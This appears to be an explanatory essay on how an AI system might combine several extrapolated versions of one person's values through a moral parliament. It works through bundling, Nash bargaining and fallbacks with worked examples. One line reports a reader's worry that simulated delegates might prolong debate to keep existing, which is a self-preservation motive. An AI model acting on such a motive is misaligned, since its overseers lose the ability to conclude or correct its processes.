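# What counts as one decision when versions of a person's values bargain and trade votes

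## Several versions of one person's wishes, and the question of what counts as one decision

A person's extrapolated wishes are the wishes that person would have with better information and more time to reflect. AI researchers have considered these wishes as a goal for very capable systems, because a system that follows every request literally will also carry out any mistakes in it. But the same person may end up wanting different things depending on where the reflection starts and which arguments it encounters, and each result may be defensible. One proposal for such cases gives each result its own imagined representatives, who vote or bargain over what the system should do. The outcome can depend on whether they settle several matters one at a time or together.

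Suppose Ruth has asked a system to settle two matters for her. It can renew the lease on her city flat or move her to her brother's town, and it can give an inheritance of hers to a hospice or to a conservation trust. One defensible extrapolation of Ruth, the family version, cares a great deal about living near her brother and mildly prefers the hospice. Another, the conservation version, cares a great deal about conservation and mildly prefers the city. The two versions have equal influence.

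The two versions disagree about both the lease and the gift. If they vote on each matter separately, both votes tie, and a separate coin toss settles each one. There is a one in four chance that Ruth stays in the city and her money goes to the hospice, in which case each version wins what it hardly cares about and loses what it cares about most. If they instead negotiate over both matters at once, the family version gives up the hospice in exchange for the conservation version giving up the flat, so Ruth moves to her brother's town and supports the trust. Both versions prefer this package to the two coin tosses. Ruth, her versions and their influence are the same under either procedure.

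### How one person can have several extrapolated versions

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal to give an advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky called that informed wish his *volition*. To find it, a system needs a procedure that starts from a model of Fred's mind, adds what the system knows and Fred does not, and works out what the altered Fred would choose. Yudkowsky called this procedure a *dynamic* and left most of it unspecified.

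Correcting one fact barely changes Fred. Yudkowsky then imagined him as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asked what code this Fred would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of teaching, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expected different possible future Freds to end up writing different programs.

The essay describes extrapolations using three rough measures, though Yudkowsky thought better ones would probably replace them. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree to a short-distance volition once someone explained it,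 a medium-distance one would take long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to him.

Spread is the main reason several versions of one person may remain. Ruth's reflection may depend on whom she meets, what she reads and what sort of person she decides to become, and Yudkowsky thought uncertainty about the last of these could affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. Becoming a different sort of person can also reduce spread. Somebody torn between two cities might predictably choose a third after becoming a nicer person. Even with perfect prediction, several versions might remain, because somebody has to define what counts as better informed and more reflective. Yudkowsky allowed that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, though they might also converge.

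His own advice was that when spread and muddle grow too large, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. That is good advice when waiting does little harm. But Ruth's lease runs out on a fixed day, and if the system does nothing, she loses a flat that one of her versions wanted to keep.

Yudkowsky's proposal concerned humankind as a whole. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, has the system do what existing people would want if they knew what it knows, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to whatever extent most of them would predictably want the same things. That test compares different people's extrapolated wishes, so it seems to require some account of what each person's wishes are. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal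 CEV* addressed this narrower problem, starting from the philosopher David Sobel's 1994 objection that ideal advisor theories produce "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so there is an idealised version for each moment, and the versions may give conflicting advice. Picking one moment looks ad hoc, and combining the versions requires a rule for trade-offs. The essay suggested simulating several versions of the person, from various starting times and along different paths of development, and seating some of them in a parliament where they vote and trade. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky replied that his proposal had called for a spread of possibilities from the start, and he called this kind of parliament the best model yet offered for dealing with them.

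### The moral parliament

The parliament came out of a different question, how people should act when they do not know which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009) discussed this question in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with his fellow philosopher Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) dates Bostrom's first suggestion of a parliament to 2006.

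Bostrom saw two obstacles to handling moral doubt by scoring each act under each theory, multiplying each score by the theory's probability, and adding up the results. First, under many moral theories, it is false that one should always maximise an expected value. Second, even theories that judge acts by their consequences may share no unit. For example, adding a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, might raise total happiness by 5 units and lower average happiness by 2. Someone who is unsure whether the total or the average matters has no obvious way to weigh the 5 against the 2.

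In Bostrom's model, each theory has a number of delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person acts on the result. His example is someone who gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest sum of happiness. The parliament would mostly serve that person's own interests, but the few utilitarian delegates could win on an issue they regard as extremely important by giving up their influence elsewhere. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

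The model therefore included trading from its first publication. Bostrom offered the model as a kind of metaphor, somewhat under-determined and not literally correct, and he did not settle how many issues the delegates consider at one sitting.

### From moral theories to versions of one person

Much of this carries over to Ruth, but the numbers of delegates need a new justification. The theories in Bostrom's parliament exclude one another, and each theory's share of the seats is the probability that it is true. Ruth's versions are not rivals for the truth in that way. If both come from one procedure whose results are hard to predict, a version's share can be the predicted chance that Ruth would arrive at it by reflecting that way. If they come from two procedures, the share measures confidence that the version's procedure is a good way of extrapolating her. But there may be no further fact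 for that confidence to be right about, since both procedures may be acceptable and neither uniquely correct. The share then looks less like a probability and more like the amount of say a version is entitled to, which somewhat weakens arguments that treat the parliament as a hedge against error.

Counting simulations would be a poor way to assign seats. If a designer ran ninety simulations of Ruth from the age of thirty and ten from the age of sixty, the younger starting point would get nine tenths of the seats for reasons unrelated to Ruth. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* raises a related worry that if most of the lives a person could live would drive them insane, a random draw might fill the parliament with insane versions.

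Ruth's versions also share one life and one set of resources, as do the moral theories a person is torn between. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) builds a model on that fact. A representative of each theory receives a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence (degree of belief) in the theory, and may spend it alone or make contracts with the other representatives. This suits a charity budget, since Ruth can split her gift between the hospice and the trust. But extrapolated wishes often concern things that are harder to divide, such as where Ruth will live, since she will have only one home.

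A parliament of different people is even further from Ruth's case. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* examines a thought experiment in which every individual has a delegate, so a bad bargain leaves some actual person worse off. But when Ruth's family version gives way to her conservation version, Ruth lives with the result, and both versions represent her. It is harder to say why versions should be treated fairly than why people should. A reader of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* raised a related doubt, asking why we should accept a parliament for comparisons inside a person if a parliament of humans is not an accepted solution to comparing one person's good with another's. The essay's answer is modest. It presents the parliament as a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what a person values, and does not try to define value.

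Another difference is that Ruth can object. Yudkowsky held that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Even for an AI, he held, the case for positive action should weaken faster than the case for a warning as the extrapolated wishes get further from the person's present ones. A designer might therefore give fewer delegates to versions that Ruth would find hard to recognise. Credence in a moral theory has no obvious counterpart to this distance.

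### Terms

A *delegate* is an imagined negotiator who pursues only the aims of one extrapolated version or one moral theory. The family version's delegates press for the move to the brother's town and have no interest in the trust. Delegates also have no selfish ends. Another reader of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* pointed out that simulated people in a parliament might have them, and might, for example, drag out the debate in order to go on existing.

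*Weight* is the share of influence a delegate starts with. In the literature on moral uncertainty, it is the person's credence in a theory. If Ruth's designers trust one extrapolation procedure twice as much as the other, the version that procedure produces gets two thirds of the weight.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one delegate better off and none worse off. Replacing Ruth's two coin tosses with the package of her brother's town and the trust is an example. The related weak Pareto principle requires that if every theory ranks one act above another, the combined verdict does too. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class of methods that violate this principle. In these methods, the context can change the weights without limit, and the verdict is sensitive enough to change with them.

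The *unit of decision* is the set of choices that delegates settle together in one vote or bargain. Ruth's lease can be a unit by itself, or the lease and the gift can form one unit. *Bundling* is settling several choices as one package, as Ruth's versions did when they exchanged the flat for the hospice. A *small-world model* describes a situation as one narrow choice, while a *grand-world model* describes it as a choice among plans that cover many choices.

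*Stakes* are how much a choice matters to a delegate compared with the other choices that delegate faces. For the family version, the lease is high-stakes and the gift is low-stakes.

### Why stakes need no common scale

Comparing stakes does not always require the common unit that Bostrom could not find. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, separate two meanings of "stakes". One is how much the lease matters to the family version compared with how much it matters to the conservation version, which requires a scale that covers both. The other is how much the lease matters to each version compared with that version's typical choice. A scale inside each version is enough to claim that the stakes in this second sense are higher for the family version.

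Gambles can show how much one issue matters to a version relative to another. If an extra one-in-ten chance of the move would just make up for losing the gift to the hospice, the lease matters ten times as much to the family version as the gift does. Multiplying all of that version's scores by a hundred leaves the ratio unchanged. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare such scales to thermometers, since a rise of twenty degrees Celsius is twice a rise of ten, and is still twice as large in Fahrenheit. The conservation version can answer the same sort of question without knowing the family version's answer. Gambles cannot show whether losing the brother's town is a greater loss to one version than losing the trust is to the other. The trade does not require that comparison, because each delegate only has to prefer what it gets to what it gives up.

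The method requires consistent answers, which a muddled version may not have. Yudkowsky noted in his comment that people judge gains and losses relative to their present position, and that experimenters can exploit this to elicit circular preferences. An extrapolation would have to remove this circularity before anyone could measure stakes.

It also helps if the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study how to learn what a person wants an automated decision rule to do. In their model, one person may hold several priorities that each carry authority, such as saving the most people and saving one's own family. Some priorities cannot be applied case by case. Someone who wants to avoid disproportionate harm to a protected group cannot say whom to spare in one accident without knowing what the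 rule does in the rest. Flanigan and Si show that when people are asked only about single cases, their answers can contain no trace of the most strongly interdependent priorities. Ruth's conservation version might likewise care about the ecological footprint of her whole life, so its view of the flat would depend on where the money goes. What counts as one decision would then affect what a single version wants, even before any bargaining begins.

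Even when the choices are independent, stakes in this sense affect the outcome only if the parliament considers more than one choice together. If only the lease is before it, each version has a preferred option, and the vote doesn't reflect that the family version cares far more about the lease than about the gift. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same in their bargaining model. When they treat two independent yes-or-no choices separately, differences in stakes don't affect the result, but when they combine the choices, each theory tends to prevail where it has more at stake.

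### Three design questions

Whoever builds a parliament for Ruth has to decide which choices to group into one decision. Newberry and Ord ask at what scale a parliament should work, with examples ranging from a single meal to dinners in general to every option a person might ever face. Wider units leave more room for compromise and less risk that a person's acts will be inconsistent, but they make it harder to work out what the delegates would agree on. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* adopts a single vote for its parliament of individuals, because an AI that followed many separate votes could end up with circular preferences, ranking one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

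The designer must also decide which trades to allow. Ruth's versions traded support on two questions that were open on the same day. They could also trade support today for a promise about next year, but new evidence about Ruth may have changed their weights by then. Grouping many choices into one unit brings little benefit if the designer forbids trades between them, and enforcing promises across separate votes may provide much of the benefit of a larger unit.

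The remaining question is whether any way of grouping choices into one decision is better than arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any unit smaller than a plan for everything seems arbitrary, and they count this against bargaining as a way to handle moral uncertainty. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that what the agent can decide on at the time determines the proper unit. If that reply fails, whoever draws up the agenda can influence where Ruth lives without any version of Ruth having agreed to it.

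## Setting the decision rule and the fallback

After settling on versions of Ruth and weights for them, her designer must still choose a rule that turns the delegates' votes or bargaining into an outcome, and a fallback for when they reach no agreement. Bundling choices helps only if the rule gives the delegates a reason to make deals, and the fallback affects how good a deal each delegate can hold out for.

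Suppose Ruth's home is decided on its own, there are four places she could live, and the family version now has 60 per cent of the weight and the conservation version 40 per cent. Each version scores the homes from 0 for its worst to 10 for its best. As before, the two versions have no common scale.

| Home | Family version (60%) | Conservation version (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother's town | 10 | 0 |
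| A village halfway | 8 | 8 |
| The city flat, with long visits to her brother | 7 | 9 |
| The city flat all year | 0 | 10 |

### Majority voting

Under majority voting, the family version's delegates choose the brother's town and get their 10 points. They would lose only 2 points by choosing the village, which would raise the other version from 0 to 8, but the other version has nothing to offer them in return. Sixty per cent of the seats gives them as much power as 99 per cent would. Bundling doesn't help either, because the same delegates would win every item in the bundle.

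If no version has more than half the seats, deals become worthwhile, but some versions may use them to shut another out. If three versions hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the seats, any two can outvote the third on everything.

In a 2014 forum thread, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, readers tried to turn Bostrom's sketch into a precise model, and one reader reported a lasting form of this problem. A parliament that controls an AI may have to vote on the design of the AI's successor, and a majority could choose a successor that represents only the majority. For example, Ruth's family version might vote to stop modelling the conservation version. Workshops on the problem had found no voting rule that reliably prevented this.

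### Proportional-chances voting

Newberry and Ord prefer a rule under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The delegates first have time to negotiate by trading votes, proposing new options and agreeing to back a compromise. Each then casts one vote on each motion, and drawing a single ballot at random would give each option the right probability of winning.

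If Ruth's delegates make no deal, she has a 60 per cent chance of moving to her brother's town and a 40 per cent chance of staying in the city all year. The family version can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points from this lottery, and the conservation version 0.4 × 10 = 4. The village gives each of them 8, so both do better by voting for it. Even a version with a large majority now has a reason to negotiate, because every vote against it adds to its chance of losing.

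The drawback of actually holding the lottery is that, if the delegates find no compromise, a version with 1 per cent of the weight has a 1 per cent chance of deciding where Ruth lives. Newberry and Ord therefore add a device that Bostrom had already used in his blog post. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord call this a "deception". They say members of a real parliament would eventually see through it, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not know about it.

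A reader of Bostrom's post showed how that ignorance can backfire. Suppose Ruth has six versions. Five have 16 per cent of the weight each, and each prefers a different town, though they care little which one she picks. The sixth, with 20 per cent, wants her to join a remote religious community, which the other five think would be terrible. Under a real lottery, the five would gain nothing by uniting behind one town, because the community's chance would still be 20 per cent. So each votes for its own favourite. The community then wins with 20 votes to each town's 16, although versions with 80 per cent of the weight hate the idea.

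Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested three repairs. The parliament could vote yes or no on one option at a time, or let delegates approve every option they find acceptable. It could also eliminate options in rounds, with delegates forgetting each round before the next, though they would then know even less.

The device is particularly awkward for extrapolated versions because they are supposed to be Ruth with better information, yet their delegates must be wrong about the procedure they are taking part in. The family version's delegates accept the village only because they fear a 40 per cent risk that does not exist. This weakens the deal's authority if that authority depends on well-informed versions of Ruth agreeing to it.

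A designer can reply that there is nobody to deceive, since the delegates are only part of a calculation. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version of their theory that works this way. It calculates what the delegates would agree to if a lottery were going to decide, then selects the option most likely to result. They argue that a theory of what to do should end in a definite plan. This answers the complaint about lying, but it's still unclear why a lottery that nobody will hold should determine how much the family version gives up. The protection for minorities is also limited. If the village and the long visits were not available, there would be no compromise, and the family version would win.

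### The Nash formula

Both the village and the city flat with long visits beat the lottery for both versions. Proportional-chances voting gives the delegates a reason to agree on one of these, but it does not say which. For that, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. With two versions, it selects the option *a* that makes this product as large as possible:

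(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^p₁ × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^p₂

u₁(a) is the score the first version gives to option *a*, and u₁(d) is the score it gives to the fallback *d*. The difference is what that version gains from agreeing on *a*. The exponent p₁ is the version's weight, as a fraction of 1. The second bracket does the same for the second version, and each further version adds another bracket. The options include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two homes, but exclude anything that leaves any version worse off than the fallback.

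The exponents come from the number of delegates in each group. Suppose 60 delegates share one set of aims, 40 share another, and the product includes each delegate's gain once. The first group's gain is then raised to the power 60 and the second's to the power 40. Using 0.6 and 0.4 instead ranks the options in the same order.

Suppose the fallback is the lottery, which is worth 6 to the family version and 4 to the conservation version. The village gives them gains of 2 and 4 over the fallback, for a product of 2^0.6 × 4^0.4, or about 2.64. The flat with long visits gives them gains of 1 and 5, for a product of about 1.90. No other home or lottery has a higher product than the village, so the formula selects the village.

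A version can't gain influence by using bigger numbers. If we multiply all of the family version's scores by 100, its gain from the village becomes 200 and its gain from the flat with visits becomes 100. Both products grow by the same factor, 100^0.6 or about 15.8, so the village still wins. Adding a constant to all of one version's scores has no effect either, because the constant cancels when we subtract the fallback.

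Why multiply the gains at all? As Kaczmarek and colleagues explain, Nash showed that for bargainers of equal weight only this solution meets four conditions:

- Rescaling a bargainer's scores changes nothing.
- The result leaves no Pareto improvement available.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have won leaves the result alone.

The product also favours even gains, since 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6. The last condition is open to dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old objection that the best result a bargainer could hope for may reasonably affect what it settles for, even if it never gets that result. Some rival formulas drop the condition for this reason.

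The exponents matter when a designer is unsure how many versions Ruth has. Suppose cooperation frees £10,000 for the versions to divide, and each cares equally about every pound it gets. The weighted formula gives the family version, with its 60 per cent weight, £6,000. If that version turns out to be two identical versions with 30 per cent each, they still get £6,000 between them. With equal exponents, one family version would get £5,000, but two identical ones counted as separate bargainers would together get about £6,667. Since simulations of one person may produce many near-copies, this favours the weighted formula.

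The formula also fails when one version does not care about the matter at all. That version's gain is zero whatever happens, so every product is zero and the formula scores all the options equally. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves lists this as an open problem. Leaving indifferent versions out of the product seems a sensible fix, but a designer has to add that rule explicitly.

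### Choosing the fallback

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike, and both can estimate what they would lose, but delegates inside one person have no comparable outcome to estimate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call talk of bargaining between theories "only metaphorical". They consider several fallbacks and say the task is to pick one that makes the whole method give satisfactory answers.

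One possible fallback gives every delegate its worst score among the available options. For Ruth's four homes, this is 0 for both versions. No home scores 0 for both, but the formula uses only the scores, so no home has to match them. This fallback is easy to calculate and never rules out an option in advance, but a hopeless option can change the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a grant-maker torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Under the first theory, cash transfers to poor people score 10, a campaign against an infectious disease scores 15 and leaflets promoting veganism score 20. Under the second, they score 10, 9 and 0. A fourth application then arrives, for migraine research that injects rats with randomly chosen chemicals. It scores −50 under the first theory and 0 under the second, so it is no better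 than the leaflets under either theory.

With equal weights, we can multiply the gains. Before the rat application, the worst scores are 10 and 0, so the product is 5 × 9 = 45 for the disease campaign and 0 × 10 = 0 for the cash transfers. Afterwards, the worst scores are −50 and 0, and the cash transfers win with 60 × 10 = 600 against the campaign's 65 × 9 = 585. Adding an application that nobody would fund has therefore moved the money from the campaign to the cash transfers, even though the theory that cares about rats prefers the campaign.

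Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to take the worst scores only over undominated options, meaning those that allow no Pareto improvement. The rat research then drops out and the disease campaign wins in both cases. But an extreme option can also be undominated. Suppose someone offers Ruth a house on a drained wetland beside her brother's. The family version scores it 10.1, slightly higher than anywhere else, and the conservation version scores it −100. The house is undominated because it is the family version's favourite. Even if nobody chooses it, it lowers the conservation version's fallback from 0 to −100, and the formula now selects the brother's town instead of the village.

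Another candidate is the *random dictator*, a lottery in which each version has a chance equal to its weight of getting its favourite option. This is the result of proportional-chances voting if the delegates make no deal, and Greaves adopts it in her talk. It guarantees each version at least what its weight alone would bring. It is undefined when a version has two equal favourites that matter differently to the others. The wetland house also distorts it, because the family version would choose the house if it won the draw, so the conservation version would give up a lot to avoid that. With this fallback, too, adding the house moves Ruth from the village to her brother's town.

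If only two options exist and the versions disagree, the random dictator and the worst-score fallback give the same result. Suppose the options are the brother's town and the city flat all year, and let *q* be the chance of the brother's town. With the worst scores as the fallback, the formula maximises q^0.6 × (1 − q)^0.4, which is highest when *q* is 0.6, the same chance the random dictator gives. This is why the size of each version's stake doesn't affect the result when the versions settle a yes-or-no choice by itself.

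The fallback can also be whatever would happen if the system did nothing. This has the advantage of being a fact about the world, but it may be an arbitrary one. In Ruth's case, which version has to persuade the other would depend on a clause her landlord wrote. If her lease lapses and she would end up at her brother's, the family version already has its favourite outcome and no reason to accept the village. If the lease renews automatically, the conservation version is in that position.

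With an unlucky fallback, even a version with hardly any weight can get its way. Suppose that a version with 1 per cent of the weight wants Ruth to live in a hermitage, and a version with the other 99 per cent wants her to live in a flat. If the system does nothing, she becomes homeless. The hermitage version thinks homelessness is no worse than the flat, but the flat version thinks it is a disaster. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition which implies that Ruth goes to the hermitage with certainty if the flat version ranks homelessness below the hermitage by more than 99 times the distance between the hermitage and the flat.

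### The moral marketplace

In the market model of Kaczmarek and colleagues, the fallback is for each representative to spend its own share of the person's resources as it likes. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) had already described bargaining between representatives who start with such shares. If Ruth's versions make no deal over her inheritance, the family version gives 60 per cent of it to the hospice and the conservation version gives 40 per cent to the trust.

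Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, compares this with the other fallbacks. When each theory values every extra pound equally, the random dictator and the worst-score fallback can also justify a proportional split, but in many other cases they do not. Suppose the family version cares most about the hospice's first pounds, so that its score is the square root of the share the hospice gets, while the conservation version values every pound for the trust equally. The weighted formula then gives the hospice about 43 per cent if the fallback is the worst scores, about 50 per cent if it is the random dictator, and 60 per cent if it is ownership. The family version dislikes the random dictator's all-or-nothing lottery and gives up money to escape it, which it doesn't need to do if it already owns its share.

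Owners can still waste their money by working against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that condemns creating anyone. Without a deal, half the money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories imply that bed nets against malaria are better than nothing, so their representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

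Shares work less well for things that can't be usefully divided. In Mining Safari, another of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves some of each. If each representative owned half the bricks and used them separately, they would partly block both shafts and every animal would die.

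The decision-maker is equally torn between two philosophers' views. Peter Singer's counts a canary's life as equal to a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's counts it a quarter as much. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. Kaczmarek and colleagues score blocking neither shaft at 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's.

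Instead of bricks, they give each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding what happens, equal to its weight. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what the winner will do. Without a contract, each would block the shaft that its own view favours:

- Singer's view can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.
- Kagan's view can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

Blocking neither gives them scores of 16 and 8, so both sign a contract to block neither, whoever wins. The product of their gains, 1 × 0.5, is also larger than for any other option or lottery. The scores of 16 and 8 don't quite match the story, in which six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. That would give scores of 18 and 9, making the contract even more attractive.

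When the marketplace uses tickets, its fallback is also a random dictator, so it differs from the parliament mainly where resources are divisible. It also raises the same discomfort about lotteries. In one case, a person gives 10 per cent credence to a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent to one that forbids it. No contract is possible, so the tickets leave a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three co-authors finds randomising plausible here and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The co-authors leave open whether to keep the lottery or take the most likely result.

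### What the designer has to stipulate

In the marketplace, there is at least a reason for the fallback, since people who bargain in a market start with what they own. But the versions' ownership is an assumption. Ruth owns her inheritance, and nothing in law or in her psychology gives 60 per cent of it to her family version. The share expresses the idea that each version deserves influence in proportion to its weight, which is reasonable for a gift of money. It helps less with her home, where the versions can own only tickets.

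The delegates also need rules of conduct, because one might threaten to vote for something that every version hates unless the others give way. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes a comment in which Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but had not fully specified what that meant. The random dictator excludes this kind of bluffing by assuming that each version would pick its true favourite. But a true favourite can have the same effect as a threat, as in the case of the wetland house.

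Extrapolation offers a less artificial fallback, which is what Ruth would do unaided. A person torn between moral theories has nobody else to hand the decision to, but a system acting for Ruth can stop and let her choose. The system can try to predict her choice, and the versions would depart from it only where none of them lost by doing so. This keeps the result closer to something she would recognise. But it also gives the strongest position to whichever version is nearest to her present habits, and those habits may include the mistakes that better information was meant to correct.

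## Working out the same choices separately and together

Once a designer has a rule and a fallback, they can calculate the effect of bundling. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with the same structure as Ruth's lease and gift, but with numbers. Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She finds two moral theories equally plausible. Total utilitarianism implies that killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and that reducing extinction risk is a much better use of the money. Common-sense morality implies that killing one is much worse than letting two die, and that helping the homeless is a slightly better use of the money.

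### Jenny's two choices

Each cell below gives the utilitarian delegate's score for a combination, followed by the common-sense delegate's score.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Whatever Jenny does with the money, letting two die instead of killing one costs the utilitarian delegate 1 point and gives the common-sense delegate 19. Whatever she does about the killing, funding the extinction work instead of the homeless gives the utilitarian delegate 19 points and costs the common-sense delegate 1. The four pairs of scores therefore come from adding up the stakes in two independent choices:

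| Choice | Utilitarian delegate | Common-sense delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one or let two die | Prefers killing, by 1 | Prefers letting die, by 19 |
| Extinction work or the homeless | Prefers extinction work, by 19 | Prefers the homeless, by 1 |

Suppose the delegates first bargain over the killing alone. They disagree about the only two options, so the weighted Nash formula gives a lottery in which each delegate's chance of getting their preferred option equals their weight. Here that is a fair coin toss. The same happens with the money. The two tosses make all four combinations equally likely, so each delegate's average score is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10) / 4 = 0.

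Now suppose the delegates bargain once over all four combinations. If the fallback is each delegate's worst score, −10, then letting two die and funding the extinction work gives each of them a gain of 19, for a product of 19 × 19 = 361. Two coin tosses would give 10 × 10 = 100, either delegate's favourite combination would give 20 × 0 = 0, and no other lottery does better than 361. In her talk, Greaves gets the same answer using the random dictator as the fallback. That lottery is worth 0 to each delegate, so the compromise gives each a gain of 9 and still has the highest product.

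So Jenny tosses a coin over whether to kill someone if she makes her choices one at a time, but certainly doesn't kill anyone if she makes them together. Removing the lotteries doesn't fix the problem with making the choices separately. In the version of the moral marketplace without lotteries, Kaczmarek and colleagues treat tied options as equally permissible, so Jenny is permitted to kill one person and also give the money to the homeless, although both theories rank that combination third out of four.

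### Why separate bargains can be worse for both delegates

The combined result of the two bargains is inefficient, even though each bargain is efficient by itself. Any change in the odds of the coin that decides about the killing would help one delegate and hurt the other, and so would any change in the odds of the coin that decides about the money.

Suppose the delegates cut the chance of killing by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of funding the extinction work by 10. The utilitarian delegate loses 0.1 points on the killing and gains 1.9 on the money. The common-sense delegate gains 1.9 on the killing and loses 0.1 on the money. Both are 1.8 points better off. After five such swaps, the chance of killing is zero, the extinction work is certain to get the money, and both delegates have moved from 0 to 9. Both therefore do better when the choices are decided together than when they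 are decided separately.

The swaps work because the delegates disagree about which choice matters more. If they all thought the killing and the money were equally important, each delegate would lose as much from a swap as it gained, so they would do just as well with two coin tosses. A designer therefore loses little by separating choices when all the versions agree on their relative importance, even if they disagree about what to do in each.

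Making the choices separately isn't always wasteful when the delegates have unequal weights. If the utilitarian delegate has 60 per cent of the weight and Jenny always takes the likelier option instead of holding a lottery, she kills one person and funds the extinction work. This is the utilitarian's favourite combination, so no alternative is better for both delegates. Separate choices may still be unfair, because the delegate with 40 per cent of the weight loses the one thing it cares about while the other wins something it hardly cares about.

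*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) connects the problem to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that the theories and the decision-maker all have preferences over gambles that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the decision-maker agrees with the theories whenever they are unanimous. If so, the decision-maker acts as if multiplying each theory's score by a fixed number and adding the results.

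Each Nash bargain, taken alone, fits some set of multipliers, but separate bargains can require different ones. Hänni and Popper say that such choices do not "hang together". In Jenny's case, a coin toss over the killing makes sense only if one point for the utilitarian counts as much as 19 points for the common-sense delegate, because at any other ratio one option would have the higher total. A coin toss over the money makes sense only if one point for the common-sense delegate counts as much as 19 for the utilitarian. If Jenny used any single ratio between those two for both choices, she would let two die and fund the extinction work.

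Hänni and Popper's own example has less extreme stakes. The first choice is worth 1 point to whichever of two theories wins it. The second is worth 2 points to one theory and 1 point to the other. If the theories have equal weights and a coin toss settles each choice, they average 1.5 and 1 points. If the theory with 2 points at stake instead gives up the first choice in return for a 90 per cent chance of winning the second, the averages rise to 1.8 and 1.1. Both theories can therefore gain from a trade even when their relative stakes differ only modestly.

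They conclude that Nash bargaining is acceptable for a single decision but irrational across several. That conclusion depends on the axioms, and Nash bargaining violates one of them, independence, which implies that if two outcomes are equally good, tossing a coin between them is no better than either. In a Nash bargain, the coin toss can be strictly better. Greaves says in her talk that it isn't obvious to her that this is an objection. But a defender of bargaining who gives up independence still has to explain why Jenny should use a procedure that both of her delegates would exchange for another, because that objection relies only on the delegates' own preferences.

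### When the weights change between choices

A series of choices can also be worse for everyone when a person will make only one of them, depending on what they learn. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, imagines someone who gives equal credence to two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one or the other to 60 per cent. The person will then choose between a safe option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a partisan one, which scores 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other.

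Someone who always follows the more credible theory will take the partisan option, whatever the argument turns out to be. But before the argument arrives, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will favour the true theory, whichever that is. On that theory, the partisan plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the safe plan is worth 4. So the person knows in advance that the partisan plan has the lower expected value whichever theory is true. Gustafsson proposes the principle that one should not follow such a plan when the better one is available.

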